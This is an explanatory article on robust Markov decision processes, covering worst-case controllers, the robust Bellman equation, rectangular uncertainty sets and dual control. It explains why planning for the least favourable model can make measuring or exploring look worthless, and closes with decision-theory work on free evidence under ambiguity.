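# Robust planning under model uncertainty and why worst-case controllers may fail to explore

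## What is a worst-case controller, and what does exploring mean for it?

Robust planning, a part of decision theory and control engineering, deals with choosing actions when the planner has only a rough idea of their effects. For example, a factory's estimate of how often a machine wears out at high speed may be wrong, as may an engineer's estimate of how strongly a valve moves the pressure in a tank. A worst-case controller, also called a robust controller, works with a set of possible models and picks the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. If the true model is in the set, the expected result is guaranteed to be no worse than the one calculated for the least favourable model. How choosing plans this way affects information gathering is less obvious.

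### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of a system that changes in discrete steps. At each step the controller observes the state *s*, picks an action *a* and receives a reward *R(s, a)*. The system then moves to a next state *s′* with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

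A policy is the controller's rule for picking actions. In general, it may use the whole history and may randomise. But Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for many objectives in a known model, it is enough to consider policies that look only at the current state and always choose the same action there. A policy's quality is its expected discounted return, which is the expected sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now counts for about 5.9.

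The best achievable return from each state, its value *V(s)*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

A planner can solve the equation by guessing *V*, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating until the values converge.

All of this assumes exact transition probabilities. In practice, people estimate them from data, and the optimal solution is often very sensitive to errors in the estimates, as Nilim and El Ghaoui point out in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

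### Nature and the robust value

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function *P* with an uncertainty set 𝒫, the collection of transition functions that the planner treats as possible. Often the set surrounds a nominal model, the single best estimate. Suilen and colleagues describe the resulting problem as a game. The controller picks actions to raise the return, and an imagined opponent called nature picks a model from the uncertainty set to lower it. Course slides from PRISM, a software tool for analysing probabilistic systems, write the robust value as

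$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V_{\pi,P}(s)$$

where π ranges over policies and the last term is the return of policy π when the model is *P*. The minimum sits inside the maximum, so each policy gets its own worst model, and the controller compares policies by those worst results.

Searching over all policies and all models at once would be hopeless for most problems. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices elsewhere, the search breaks up into small local problems and the Bellman equation survives with one change:

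$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big\}$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved a version in which the controller minimises cost and nature maximises it. They also proved that, for discounted problems over an infinite horizon, the optimal value is the same whether nature is static (one model for the whole run) or dynamic (a new one at every step). The extra computation is small for the uncertainty sets they recommend.

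One step of the calculation shows what the inner minimum does. Take a machine with two states, sound and worn, and suppose that earlier rounds have put their values at 10 and 4. The discount factor is 0.9. While the machine is sound, the controller can run it fast or slow:

| Speed | Reward now | Chance of staying sound | Total under the best estimate | Total under the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
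| Fast | 3 | 0.5 to 0.9, best estimate 0.7 | 10.38 | 9.30 |
| Slow | 2 | 0.8 to 0.9, best estimate 0.85 | 10.19 | 9.92 |

For the fast setting, the best estimate gives 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) = 10.38. Nature puts as much probability as the interval allows on the less valuable state, which lowers the chance of staying sound to 0.5 and the total to 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 9.30. A controller that uses the nominal model runs the machine fast. The worst-case controller runs it slowly, records 9.92 as the new value of the sound state, and goes on to the next round. With more than two possible next states, the procedure is much the same. Suilen and colleagues give an algorithm that sorts the next states by value, gives each its lowest allowed probability, and then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first.

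### Not knowing the state and not knowing the model

The controller in that example could see whether the machine was sound. Often a controller cannot see the state directly, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The controller then keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what it does not observe, and updates it as observations arrive. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, use the example of a drone that flies along a corridor while wind pushes it about. Suppose the drone's controller assigns probability 0.7 to being in the left half of the corridor. A sensor then reports "left", which it does 90% of the time when the drone is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the belief in "left" rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91. Because the state is hidden, the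 policy must map beliefs to actions.

Uncertainty about the model is separate from uncertainty about the state. The drone's controller may have the drone's position to the centimetre but lack the wind speed, or the distance the drone moves for a given motor setting.

These two kinds of ignorance have different remedies. To find out where the drone is, the controller can take a reading. In the framework of Krale and colleagues, each action combines a control action, which moves the system, with a measuring action, which affects only what the controller learns. A reading incurs a fixed penalty and returns the exact state. Without one, the controller observes nothing.

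To find out how the drone responds to its motors, the controller has to use the motors. Control engineers often write a system as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where *x* is the state, *u* the input that the controller applies, *w* a disturbance, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, notes that the matrix *B* cannot be studied unless an input is active. The reason is plain from the equation: with *u* at zero, the term *Bu* vanishes, and even a perfect record of the states carries no trace of *B*. Choosing an input partly or wholly for what its outcome will reveal about the model is called probing.

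Measuring and probing partly overlap. A series of exact position readings also shows how the wind pushes the drone, and Krale and colleagues mention that measuring can improve the model, although their framework leaves this benefit out. In principle, a planner can also turn model uncertainty into state uncertainty. Suilen and colleagues describe how to merge a finite set of candidate models into one large process whose state includes a hidden variable for which model is true. To hold a belief over that variable, however, the planner must first say how likely each model is, and a worst-case controller has only an uncertainty set, without those probabilities.

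### Uncertainty that data can remove

Suilen and colleagues follow common usage in calling uncertainty epistemic when more data would reduce it and aleatoric when it is inherent in the system, like the randomness of a die with known odds. They stress that an uncertainty set is not necessarily epistemic, so it is a further assumption that more data would shrink a particular set.

Uncertainty is easier to reduce when the unknown quantity is constant. If the machine's chance of staying sound at high speed is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.136 after 100 independent trials and about ±0.014 after 10,000. The uncertainty set can shrink along with the interval. In *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019) build such a set for the matrices *A* and *B* of a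 linear system. The set contains the true matrices with a chosen probability, and each observed pair of state and input tightens it in the directions that pair excited. The controller's behaviour therefore determines the directions in which the set shrinks.

Suppose a designer trains a controller in a simulator and allows for the real machine's wear probability to differ from the simulated one by up to 0.1. A million more simulated runs would determine the simulator's probability almost exactly but leave the allowance at 0.1, because simulated data contain no information about the gap between simulator and machine. Data from the real machine might remove this uncertainty, provided that the controller can still learn after deployment and the machine does not keep changing in the meantime. Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" therefore depends on the available data, and exploring the simulator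 more thoroughly does not reduce this part of the controller's uncertainty.

### The value of information, and regret

Umenberger and colleagues argue that reducing uncertainty matters only as far as it helps the controller reach its goal. The value of information measures this help as the expected return when the controller acts after seeing an observation, minus the expected return when it acts without seeing it.

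In the drone example, the belief in "left" is 0.7. If steering correctly for the drone's true position earns 10 and steering wrongly earns nothing, the best choice without a reading is to steer for the left, with an expected return of 7. With an exact reading, the drone always steers correctly and earns 10. The reading is therefore worth 3, so the controller should measure if doing so deducts 1 from the return, but not if it deducts 4. A reading that could not change the choice of action would be worth nothing, however accurate it was. Krale and colleagues make the same comparison with the deduction included. They define measuring value as the expected value of acting with a measurement minus that of acting without one, and the controller measures when the difference is not negative. These expected values depend on the model, and a worst-case controller computes them using the model that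 nature picks.

Regret is how much less a controller earns than a stated benchmark. If the machine's true probabilities are the best estimates in the table, the worst-case controller's slow setting earns 10.19 where the fast one would have earned 10.38, so its regret against the best action for the true model is 0.19. If the true probabilities are at the bottom of both ranges, the slow setting has no regret, and a controller that ran the machine fast has a regret of 0.62. In learning problems, regret usually accumulates over time. A controller that makes the same mistake a thousand times, adding 0.19 each time, accumulates a regret of 190, while one that learns early to avoid the mistake accumulates far less.

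### Dual control

The idea that a single input can both steer a system and reveal how it behaves goes back to the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), he introduced what he called dual control and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal controller. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described the method as a combination of trial actions to gain knowledge and directive actions to bring the system to the required state. This division is now more commonly called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff, according to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

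Steering and probing can conflict, because an input large enough to be informative may also disturb the system. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked this out for a system with one state and two periods. Everything about the system is known except the gain *b*, which determines how strongly the input moves the state. The controller has a prior distribution for *b* and tries to minimize the expected total of penalties on large states and large inputs, so this is an average-case problem with no adversary.

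In one of their seven cases, the prior for *b* has mean zero, so the input may push the state up or down, with no indication of which. A common shortcut is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were true. Here the best estimate is that the input does nothing, so the controller applies no input and gains no information about *b* to use in the second period. Three more elaborate algorithms also chose a first input of zero. All four had an average cost of 24.10 over 10,000 simulated runs. The controller that Bar-Shalom and Tse designed to account for the benefit of later knowledge applied an input of 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70. The best first input, which they found by search, was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

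In each of the other six cases, at least one rival did better than the probing controller, and uncertainty about *b* was mostly a reason for caution, meaning a smaller input than the best estimate alone would suggest. In one case, certainty equivalence gave a first input of 2.53, while the best was 1.63. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the simpler methods' good results partly to the short horizon and partly to accidental learning, since any input applied for ordinary control also revealed something about *b*. Learning from such data without acting to obtain it is called passive learning. It fails when ordinary control produces no informative data, as happened when the first input was zero.

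A worst-case controller chooses every action, including whether to measure or probe, by the return it would get under the least favourable model in its uncertainty set. By that rule, information that is useful and easy to obtain can appear worthless. Krale and colleagues found that optimal robust policies may take fewer measurements when model uncertainty is high than when it is lower, even where measuring would reduce the uncertainty.

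## Why can planning for the worst model make information look worthless?

Planning for the worst case can discourage information gathering for two reasons. Under the least favourable model, there may be nothing useful to learn. Alternatively, the worst case may allow the unknown quantity to change after each observation, so that past observations don't help predict it. An example with ten repeated choices shows the difference. At each step, the controller picks one option, called an "arm" after the lever of a slot machine, and the payoffs are added up without discounting.

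### Nothing to find under the worst model

A safe arm gives a reward of 0.4 at every step. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 at every step in the good model and 0 at every step in the bad one. Either model could be true, but the controller can identify the true one by pulling the risky arm once.

| Plan | Total in the good model | Total in the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Try the risky arm once, then use the better arm | 10 | 3.6 |
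| Always use the safe arm | 4 | 4 |
| Always use the risky arm | 10 | 0 |

Trying the risky arm once can lose 0.4, the safe payoff for one step, and can gain 6. The worst-case policy never tries it, because it ranks plans by their totals in the bad model, where always using the safe arm earns 4 and trying the risky arm first earns 3.6. In that model, the controller goes back to the safe arm after the trial, which it would have used anyway. The observation has no value there because it changes no later decision, and the trial still lowers the total by 0.4.

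The worst-case policy would refuse the trial even in a longer run of 1,000 steps, where the trial would gain 600 in the good model and lose 0.4 in the bad one. Randomizing does not change this, because a controller that tries with probability *q* has a worst-case total of 4 − 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is 0. The refusal is correct by the worst-case standard because no plan can guarantee more than 4. It looks odd only to someone who gives the good model some weight. A planner who thought the good model 10% likely would expect a total of 4.24 from the trial and would make it.

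### An answer that nature can change

Now suppose there are two risky arms, A and B, as well as the safe one. One risky arm pays 1 and the other pays 0. Static nature picks the paying arm before the first step and cannot change it afterwards.

The controller pulls A. If A gives a reward, the controller stays with it and earns 10. If A gives nothing, the controller switches to B and earns 9. Trying A once guarantees at least 9, against 4 for the safe arm, so the worst-case policy explores without any added incentive. Uncertainty is as large as before, with two possible models, but here each model contains a good arm.

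Dynamic nature, by contrast, may reset the chosen arm's payoff at every step. It sets the payoff to 0 whenever the controller pulls a risky arm. The controller can switch arms at any step, but pulling A reveals only A's payoff at that step. Ten risky pulls earn 0, one risky pull followed by nine safe pulls earns 3.6, and ten safe pulls earn 4, so always pulling the safe arm now gives the best guarantee.

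The choice between static and dynamic nature is a modelling assumption about the real system. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, argue that in practice people usually want robustness to a range of models that each stay fixed during a run. Their example is a controller that has to work on aircraft with different masses and geometries. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to use a dynamic nature that can also react to the past. A real system may contain hidden variables that the simulator lacks, and its behaviour then appears to depend on the past.

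Even so, most robust reinforcement learning algorithms use the dynamic version, as Zouitine and colleagues point out. The main attraction is computational.

### Rectangular sets and dynamic programming

The robust Bellman equation assigns one number, *V(s′)*, to each possible next state. One number is enough only if nature's options from *s′* onwards do not depend on its earlier choices. Suppose a machine's chances of wearing out at high speed and at low speed had to add up to a fixed amount. The worst value from the next state on would then depend on what nature had already chosen, so the planner would have to track that choice too. A rectangular set rules out such links, which allows the planner to use dynamic programming, calculating long-run values one step at a time.

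Suilen and colleagues illustrate the degrees of linkage with a state in which the controller can take action *a* or *b*. If nature can choose a transition probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for each action independently, the set is rectangular. If the probability for *b* must be twice the probability for *a*, the set is only s-rectangular, meaning that nature chooses independently across states but not across actions in the same state. If the same number also sets a transition probability in another state, the set is non-rectangular.

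Rectangular sets are convenient, but they can allow worst cases that no real process could produce. Wang and colleagues use the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. In an s-rectangular model, the worst-case distribution of demand can depend on the current stock level. In a rectangular model, it can also depend on the order size, so the shop has to plan for low demand after a large order and high demand after a small one, even though customers never see the order.

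The uncertainty set for the two risky arms is not rectangular, because if A pays, B cannot. Making it rectangular requires letting nature choose the two payoffs separately, which adds a model where both arms pay and one where neither does. If neither arm pays, exploring finds nothing, so the best guarantee drops from 9 to 4 even if nature is static. The second example then becomes a version of the first.

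This is also the intuition behind Nilim and El Ghaoui's finding that static and dynamic nature give the same value. Suilen and colleagues credit a version for rectangular sets and stationary policies to Iyengar, another pioneer of robust Markov decision processes. A stationary policy chooses actions the same way on every visit to a state. Against such a policy, nature faces an ordinary decision problem, in which its worst choice for a given state and action is the same on every visit, so letting it choose differently each time makes the worst case no worse.

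Zouitine and colleagues base an algorithm on this equivalence. It solves an ordinary problem for one fixed model, searches the uncertainty set for the model in which the resulting policy does worst, adds that model to a growing list, and repeats. They consider only stationary policies but warn that the best policy against static nature may be non-stationary.

### What a controller gains by remembering

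That warning matters because a controller has to remember what it observes in order to learn from it. The ten-step example has only one state, so a stationary policy cannot record the result of a trial and cannot carry out the plan "try A and switch if it fails". The equivalence for stationary policies therefore leaves open whether a controller that remembers its history could do better against static nature.

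With a rectangular set, a controller that learns cannot guarantee more than the robust value, as Wang and colleagues prove for discounted problems over an infinite horizon. In outline, the argument starts by solving the robust Bellman equation, which gives a worst distribution for every state and action. Because the set is rectangular, these distributions together form one model that nature is allowed to pick, and static nature can pick it for the whole run. Even a controller that knew this model exactly could earn no more than the robust value under it, so a controller that has to learn the model cannot earn more either.

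Learning can pay when nature's choices are linked. Wang and colleagues give an example much like the two risky arms. From an initial state, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward −1, after which the system returns to the start. Static nature decides once which action is the good one. The controller picks at random the first time and afterwards repeats the action if it worked or changes it if it did not. The first attempt earns zero on average, and every later attempt earns 1, so the expected discounted return is

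$$\gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^7 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 0.9 this is about 3.84. The robust Bellman equation gives a value of 0 for the same problem, because it treats each return to the initial state as a new problem in which nothing is known. A designer who relied on the equation would see no benefit in a policy that earns about 3.84 under either model.

In another example from Wang and colleagues, with γ = 0.8, the controller needs only a clock, not a full memory. Under one model the first action always keeps the system in its initial state, and under the other it never does. At step one, the controller can therefore tell which model is true by checking whether the system is still in that state. It can guarantee a value of 1.2, while the robust Bellman equation gives 1. Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that dynamic programming fails when the controller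 can learn something about nature's choice over time.

How much there is to learn also depends on whether nature sees the controller's action before it moves. Suilen and colleagues describe a single choice between two actions, each with a payoff of 50 or 100. Nature picks one number between 0.1 and 0.9, which is both the chance of 50 under action *a* and the chance of 100 under action *b*. If nature sees the action first, it can hold the expected payoff to 55 whichever action the controller takes. If it does not, its best choice is 0.5, and the expected payoff is 75.

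The other detail is whether the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models. Suppose static nature can fix any probability α that A is the paying arm at each step, with B paying otherwise. The worst case for the controller is α = 0.5, because each arm then pays half the time and there is no better arm for data to reveal. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a controller that may randomise gains nothing from its memory when the set is convex, compact and s-rectangular.

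The table gives the best guarantee for the two risky arms under four assumptions about nature. All totals are expected payoffs over ten steps.

| What nature may do | Best guarantee | How the controller secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the paying arm before the first step | 9.5 | Toss a coin for the first pull, then stay or switch |
| Fix the chance α that A rather than B pays | 5 | Toss a coin at every step |
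| Pick a new paying arm at every step without seeing the pull | 5 | Toss a coin at every step |
| Set the pulled arm's payoff at every step after seeing the pull | 4 | Use the safe arm |

Only the controller in the top row learns anything. The controllers in the middle rows still prefer the risky arms to the safe one, but they do so because a coin toss makes their pulls unpredictable, and they can ignore every payoff they observe.

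For static nature and s-rectangular sets that are not convex, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that explores and then exploits. The controller first visits every state and tries every action a set number of times. It then estimates the model, computes a decision rule from the estimate and follows that rule from then on. Wang and colleagues assume that the controller can get from any state to any other under every model in the set, so no trial leaves it permanently stuck. As γ approaches 1, the policy's shortfall against the best history-dependent policy becomes negligible relative to the effective length of the run, 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee is useful for long runs, where the reward lost to exploring is averaged over many steps, but it is weak for a run as short as ten steps.

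### How hard are non-rectangular problems?

Keeping the links between nature's choices preserves the reward for learning, but it can make planning intractable. Much of the evidence consists of proofs that these planning problems are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

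According to the survey by Suilen and colleagues, a planner can find the worst-case value of a given policy in polynomial time for convex sets that are rectangular or s-rectangular. For general non-rectangular sets, even this is NP-hard, a result from a 2013 paper by Wiesemann and two co-authors. That result concerns evaluating a given policy, and it left open whether planning would still be hard if evaluation were easy.

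In April 2026, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, answered that question for finite uncertainty sets. Evaluation is easy with a finite set, because the planner can compute the policy's cost under each model in turn and take the highest. They proved that finding even a nearly optimal policy is nonetheless NP-hard. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle about satisfying many logical conditions at once, as a robust planning problem. It covers any allowed error ε below

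$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

In this setting the cost per step lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 no policy's total cost can exceed 10. The bound is then about 3.6, so even finding a policy within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard.

They proved a similar result for problems in which the transition probabilities form a finite rectangular set but nature also picks one of several cost functions for the whole run. With γ = 0.9, solving that problem to within an error below about 0.37 is NP-hard. Planning can therefore still be hard when transitions are chosen independently, if another part of the model, here the costs, remains linked. The result also means that when a planner must keep several kinds of cost below fixed limits under every model, even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

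Kitamura and colleagues also show that a popular shortcut, projected subgradient descent, can fail. It starts with some policy and repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities in a direction that lowers its worst-case cost. Earlier papers had claimed that this method finds a nearly optimal policy for very general uncertainty sets. The counterexample has three states, two actions and only two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost, although another policy has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. If the method starts at the poor policy and takes small enough steps, it stays near that policy.

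The method does work if each policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities. It also works if a single worst-case model gives the highest long-run cost for every state and action, a condition that rectangular sets satisfy. Whether it works for s-rectangular sets is still an open question, although dynamic programming can solve many of those problems efficiently.

The 2026 hardness results have two limits that matter for learning. First, they concern stationary policies, which cannot remember the outcome of a trial. Allowing memory enlarges the set of policies, and a hardness proof for the smaller set does not automatically apply to the larger one. Zouitine and colleagues describe the search for the best non-stationary policy against static nature as NP-hard, but only in a footnote. Second, NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and other instances can be easy.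 For example, the ten-step problem with two risky arms is non-rectangular, but a reader can solve it by mental arithmetic.

### When the worst model makes the state seem known

In the examples so far, the controller did not know the model but saw every payoff. Krale and colleagues study controllers that also cannot see their state unless they take a measurement, which reduces their payoff. They assume a rectangular set and a dynamic nature whose choices can depend on the true state. Suilen and colleagues report that when states are hidden, static and dynamic nature can give different values even with a rectangular set. This difference does not arise in the two small examples below, because each has only one uncertain transition and the system passes through it once.

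In the LUCKY-UNLUCKY example, the system first moves to an unlucky state with probability *p* and to a lucky one otherwise. Nature picks *p*, up to a maximum of *p*<sub>max</sub>. The controller then chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives 1 in the lucky state and −1 in the unlucky one. Before choosing, it can give up 0.2 in reward to find out which state it is in.

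Krale and colleagues first present the example with infinite gains and losses and then replace them with these finite payoffs in an appendix. Without discounting, the controller has three sensible strategies:

- Taking the risky action without measuring earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*.
- Taking the safe action without measuring earns 0.
- Measuring, and taking the risky action only in the lucky state, earns (1 − *p*) − 0.2 = 0.8 − *p*.

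A higher *p* lowers the return of both strategies that ever use the risky action and doesn't change the return of the safe strategy. The worst case is therefore *p*<sub>max</sub> whether or not the controller measures.

| *p*<sub>max</sub> | Risky, no measurement | Safe, no measurement | Measure first | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | Risky, no measurement |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Measure first |
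| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Measure first |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | Safe, no measurement |

Measuring beats the blind risky action when 0.8 − *p*<sub>max</sub> is greater than 1 − 2*p*<sub>max</sub>, which means when *p*<sub>max</sub> is above 0.2. It beats the safe action when *p*<sub>max</sub> is below 0.8. (The appendix at one point states the condition for not measuring as *p*<sub>max</sub> < *c*, where *c* is the measuring cost. The formula before it implies 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub> < *c*, which matches the upper limit of 0.8.)

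As *p*<sub>max</sub> rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the range of possible models widens and the controller stops measuring. The mechanism is the same as in the ten-step example with a single risky arm, but the hidden state makes it easier to miss. A wide range for *p* means that the designer knows little about the system, yet the worst-case controller plans with the single value 0.9. It therefore believes with probability 0.9 that it is in the unlucky state, and because it is nearly certain of its state, it assigns little value to measuring it.

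If the true *p* were 0.3, measuring first would earn 0.5 on average. The worst-case policy for *p*<sub>max</sub> = 0.9 would still take the safe action and earn 0.

### When the worst model depends on measuring

A second example from Krale and colleagues, called A-B, shows that an adversarial nature can also make a measurement more attractive. The uncertain step leads to one state with probability *p* and to another with probability 1 − *p*, and nature may choose any *p* from 0 to 1. Action *a* gives a reward of 0.8 in the first state, and action *b* gives a reward of 1 in the second. The wrong action gives no reward in either state.

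If the controller measures, it always takes the right action. The worst case is then *p* = 1, where the controller is always in the state with the smaller reward for the right action, and it receives 0.8 minus the measuring cost *c*.

If the controller does not measure, *p* = 1 would be a poor choice for nature. The controller would be sure of its state, take action *a* and earn the full 0.8 without paying for a measurement. Nature does more damage by making the state hard to guess. Action *a* now earns 0.8*p* on average, and action *b* earns 1 − *p*. The better of the two is lowest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/1.8, or about 0.556, where both earn 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444. The value of measuring is the difference between the two guarantees:

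$$0.8 - \frac{0.8}{1.8} - c = 0.8\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.8}\right) - c \approx 0.356 - c$$

The worst-case controller therefore measures if the cost is below about 0.356. (The appendix gives the same formula, but it appears to swap the labels for acting with and without a measurement.)

A planner that fixed *p* = 1 in advance, because that is the worst model for a controller that can see its state, would get the opposite answer. With *p* = 1 the state is already known, so measuring would be worth −*c*, and the planner would never do it at any positive cost. Krale and colleagues ran experiments on A-B in which a baseline that planned with this fixed worst model did not measure optimally. Their own algorithm, which computes a separate worst model for each measuring choice, did.

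The figure of 0.356 is the amount by which measuring raises the return the controller can guarantee. It is not the benefit of measuring in any particular system, because it compares returns under two different models, and a real system's transition probabilities do not change when a sensor is switched on. Before subtracting its cost, the measurement is worth nothing if *p* is really 1 and about 0.444 if *p* is really 0.556.

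In A-B, an unpredictable outcome hurts the controller more than a predictable bad one, so the worst model is one in which measuring helps. In LUCKY-UNLUCKY, the controller can retreat to a safe action, so the worst model makes the bad state likely, and measuring becomes less useful. High model uncertainty can therefore increase or decrease measuring, depending on what the controller can do without the information.

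Krale and colleagues consider it reasonable to refuse to measure when the environment must be treated as an adversary, as in security. They consider it unwanted when the policy should perform well under all possible models, for example when the uncertainty set is a confidence interval computed from data. If an interval reaches 0.9 because the sample was small, that is not evidence that the true probability is 0.9. They therefore propose measurement leniency, which allows extra measurements that are worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. They would also measure more freely when the observations could help improve the model. Their equations omit this benefit because dynamic nature can choose a new transition probability at every step.

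## Does a worst-case decision maker always learn too little?

A worst-case controller may refuse a measurement because taking it would do more harm than good under the least favourable model. Economists and philosophers have studied the same rule in people and institutions. In some of their models, a worst-case agent learns less than an ordinary one, but in others it keeps searching for longer. In one simple case, it would even pay to avoid hearing a fact that is free.

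In most of these models, the agent has a set of prior distributions instead of a single one, a situation known as ambiguity. It ranks choices by their lowest expected payoff across the set. The usual benchmark is a Bayesian agent, which maximizes its expected payoff under a single prior.

### Free evidence and the Bayesian

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a Bayesian's expected payoff. Write *P(e)* for the probability of observing *e*, and *U(a | e)* for the expected payoff of action *a* once the agent has observed *e*. Then

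$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a \mid e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a \mid e)$$

On the left, the agent picks one action before looking, while on the right it looks first and then picks the best action for what it saw. The action it would have picked without looking is still available after every observation, so the right side cannot be smaller. It is larger whenever some possible observation would make a different action strictly better.

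The proof assumes that observing is free and does not alter the payoffs, and that the agent will then update by Bayes' rule and choose well. It also uses the same *P* on both sides. A worst-case agent can violate this last condition, because the prior that is least favourable before an observation may not be least favourable after it.

### Two coins

Suppose someone tosses two coins and hides the results. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads with an unknown probability *q* between 0.1 and 0.9, independently of the first. An agent may buy a bet for 4 that pays 10 if the first coin shows heads. Before deciding, it can find out for free whether the two coins match.

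A match has probability 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 for every *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first coin shows heads is 0.5*q*/0.5 = *q* after a match and 1 − *q* after a mismatch.

| Chance of heads for the second coin | First coin heads, before the announcement | After "match" | After "mismatch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

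Before the announcement, every prior gives the first coin a probability of exactly 0.5. Afterwards the probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9, whichever announcement the agent hears. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) studied this effect, in which a set of probabilities widens whatever the agent observes, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

Without the announcement, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 under every prior, and the agent buys it. After either announcement, the lowest expected payoff is 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3, so the agent declines and gets 0. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 1 not to hear whether the coins match.

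A Bayesian who thought *q* was 0.9 would want to hear the announcement. It would buy the bet only after a match, when the expected payoff is 5, and so would average 2.5, compared with 1 from betting blindly. For any single *q*, the announcement has positive value below 0.4 or above 0.6 and zero value in between, so it never does harm.

### Committing to a plan, or enlarging the set

One reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan in advance and keep to it. If it plans to buy the bet whatever it hears, it expects 1 under every prior. If it plans to buy only after a match, it expects 0.5(10*q* − 4), which is −1.5 when *q* is 0.1. Buying only after a mismatch has the same worst case. The best plan is therefore to buy whatever the announcement, so hearing it does no harm. The same is true of any free evidence, because an agent that can commit to a plan can always choose one that ignores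 the evidence.

Committing to the plan is hard because, once the agent hears "match", its worst case under the updated priors is −3 and it wants to abandon the plan. This preference reversal violates dynamic consistency. Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, explain that the worst cases after different observations need not come from the same prior. In the coin example, the worst case is *q* = 0.1 after a match and *q* = 0.9 after a mismatch, even though the second coin has only one bias.

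Epstein and Schneider (2003) restored consistency by enlarging the set of probabilities until it contains every such combination. Economists call the enlarged set rectangular, and it plays the same role as a rectangular uncertainty set in robust planning. For the two coins, it includes a distribution in which the chance of heads is 0.1 after either a match or a mismatch, so the first coin lands heads with probability 0.1 overall. The agent now refuses the bet both before and after the announcement, so it never reverses itself and has no reason to avoid listening. However, it no longer treats a fair coin as fair.

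The enlargement also depends on which observations the agent expects. If nobody is going to announce whether the coins match, there are no later worst cases to combine, and the agent may keep the original set and buy a bet worth 1. It would still do better without the announcement than with it, so enlarging the set does not show that free evidence is harmless, even though it removes the reversal within each situation.

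Epstein and Ji nevertheless defend consistency as a standard for advice. They see no reason to recommend a criterion that produces plans the agent will want to break, and then advise the agent to outwit its future self. Bradley and Steele (2016) address the underlying conflict in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* Paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, but having imprecise beliefs seems reasonable when the evidence is thin. In the coin example, the agent pays to keep itself from later refusing a bet that it now considers good under every prior. Whether that is irrational depends on whether the later refusal is a mistake or a proper response to what the agent has heard.

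### Searching too long

An agent that can neither commit to a plan in advance nor accept the enlarged set can instead predict what its later self will do and take that as given. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) find that such an agent can gather information for too long as well as stop too soon.

Their agent must choose between two irreversible actions, such as launching a drug or abandoning it. It can postpone the choice to look for proof that the drug works, at a constant cost per unit of time. Proof arrives at random, at a constant average rate, if the drug works and never arrives if it doesn't, so every month without proof makes the drug look less promising. The agent updates each of its priors by Bayes' rule and uses whichever updated belief is worst for it.

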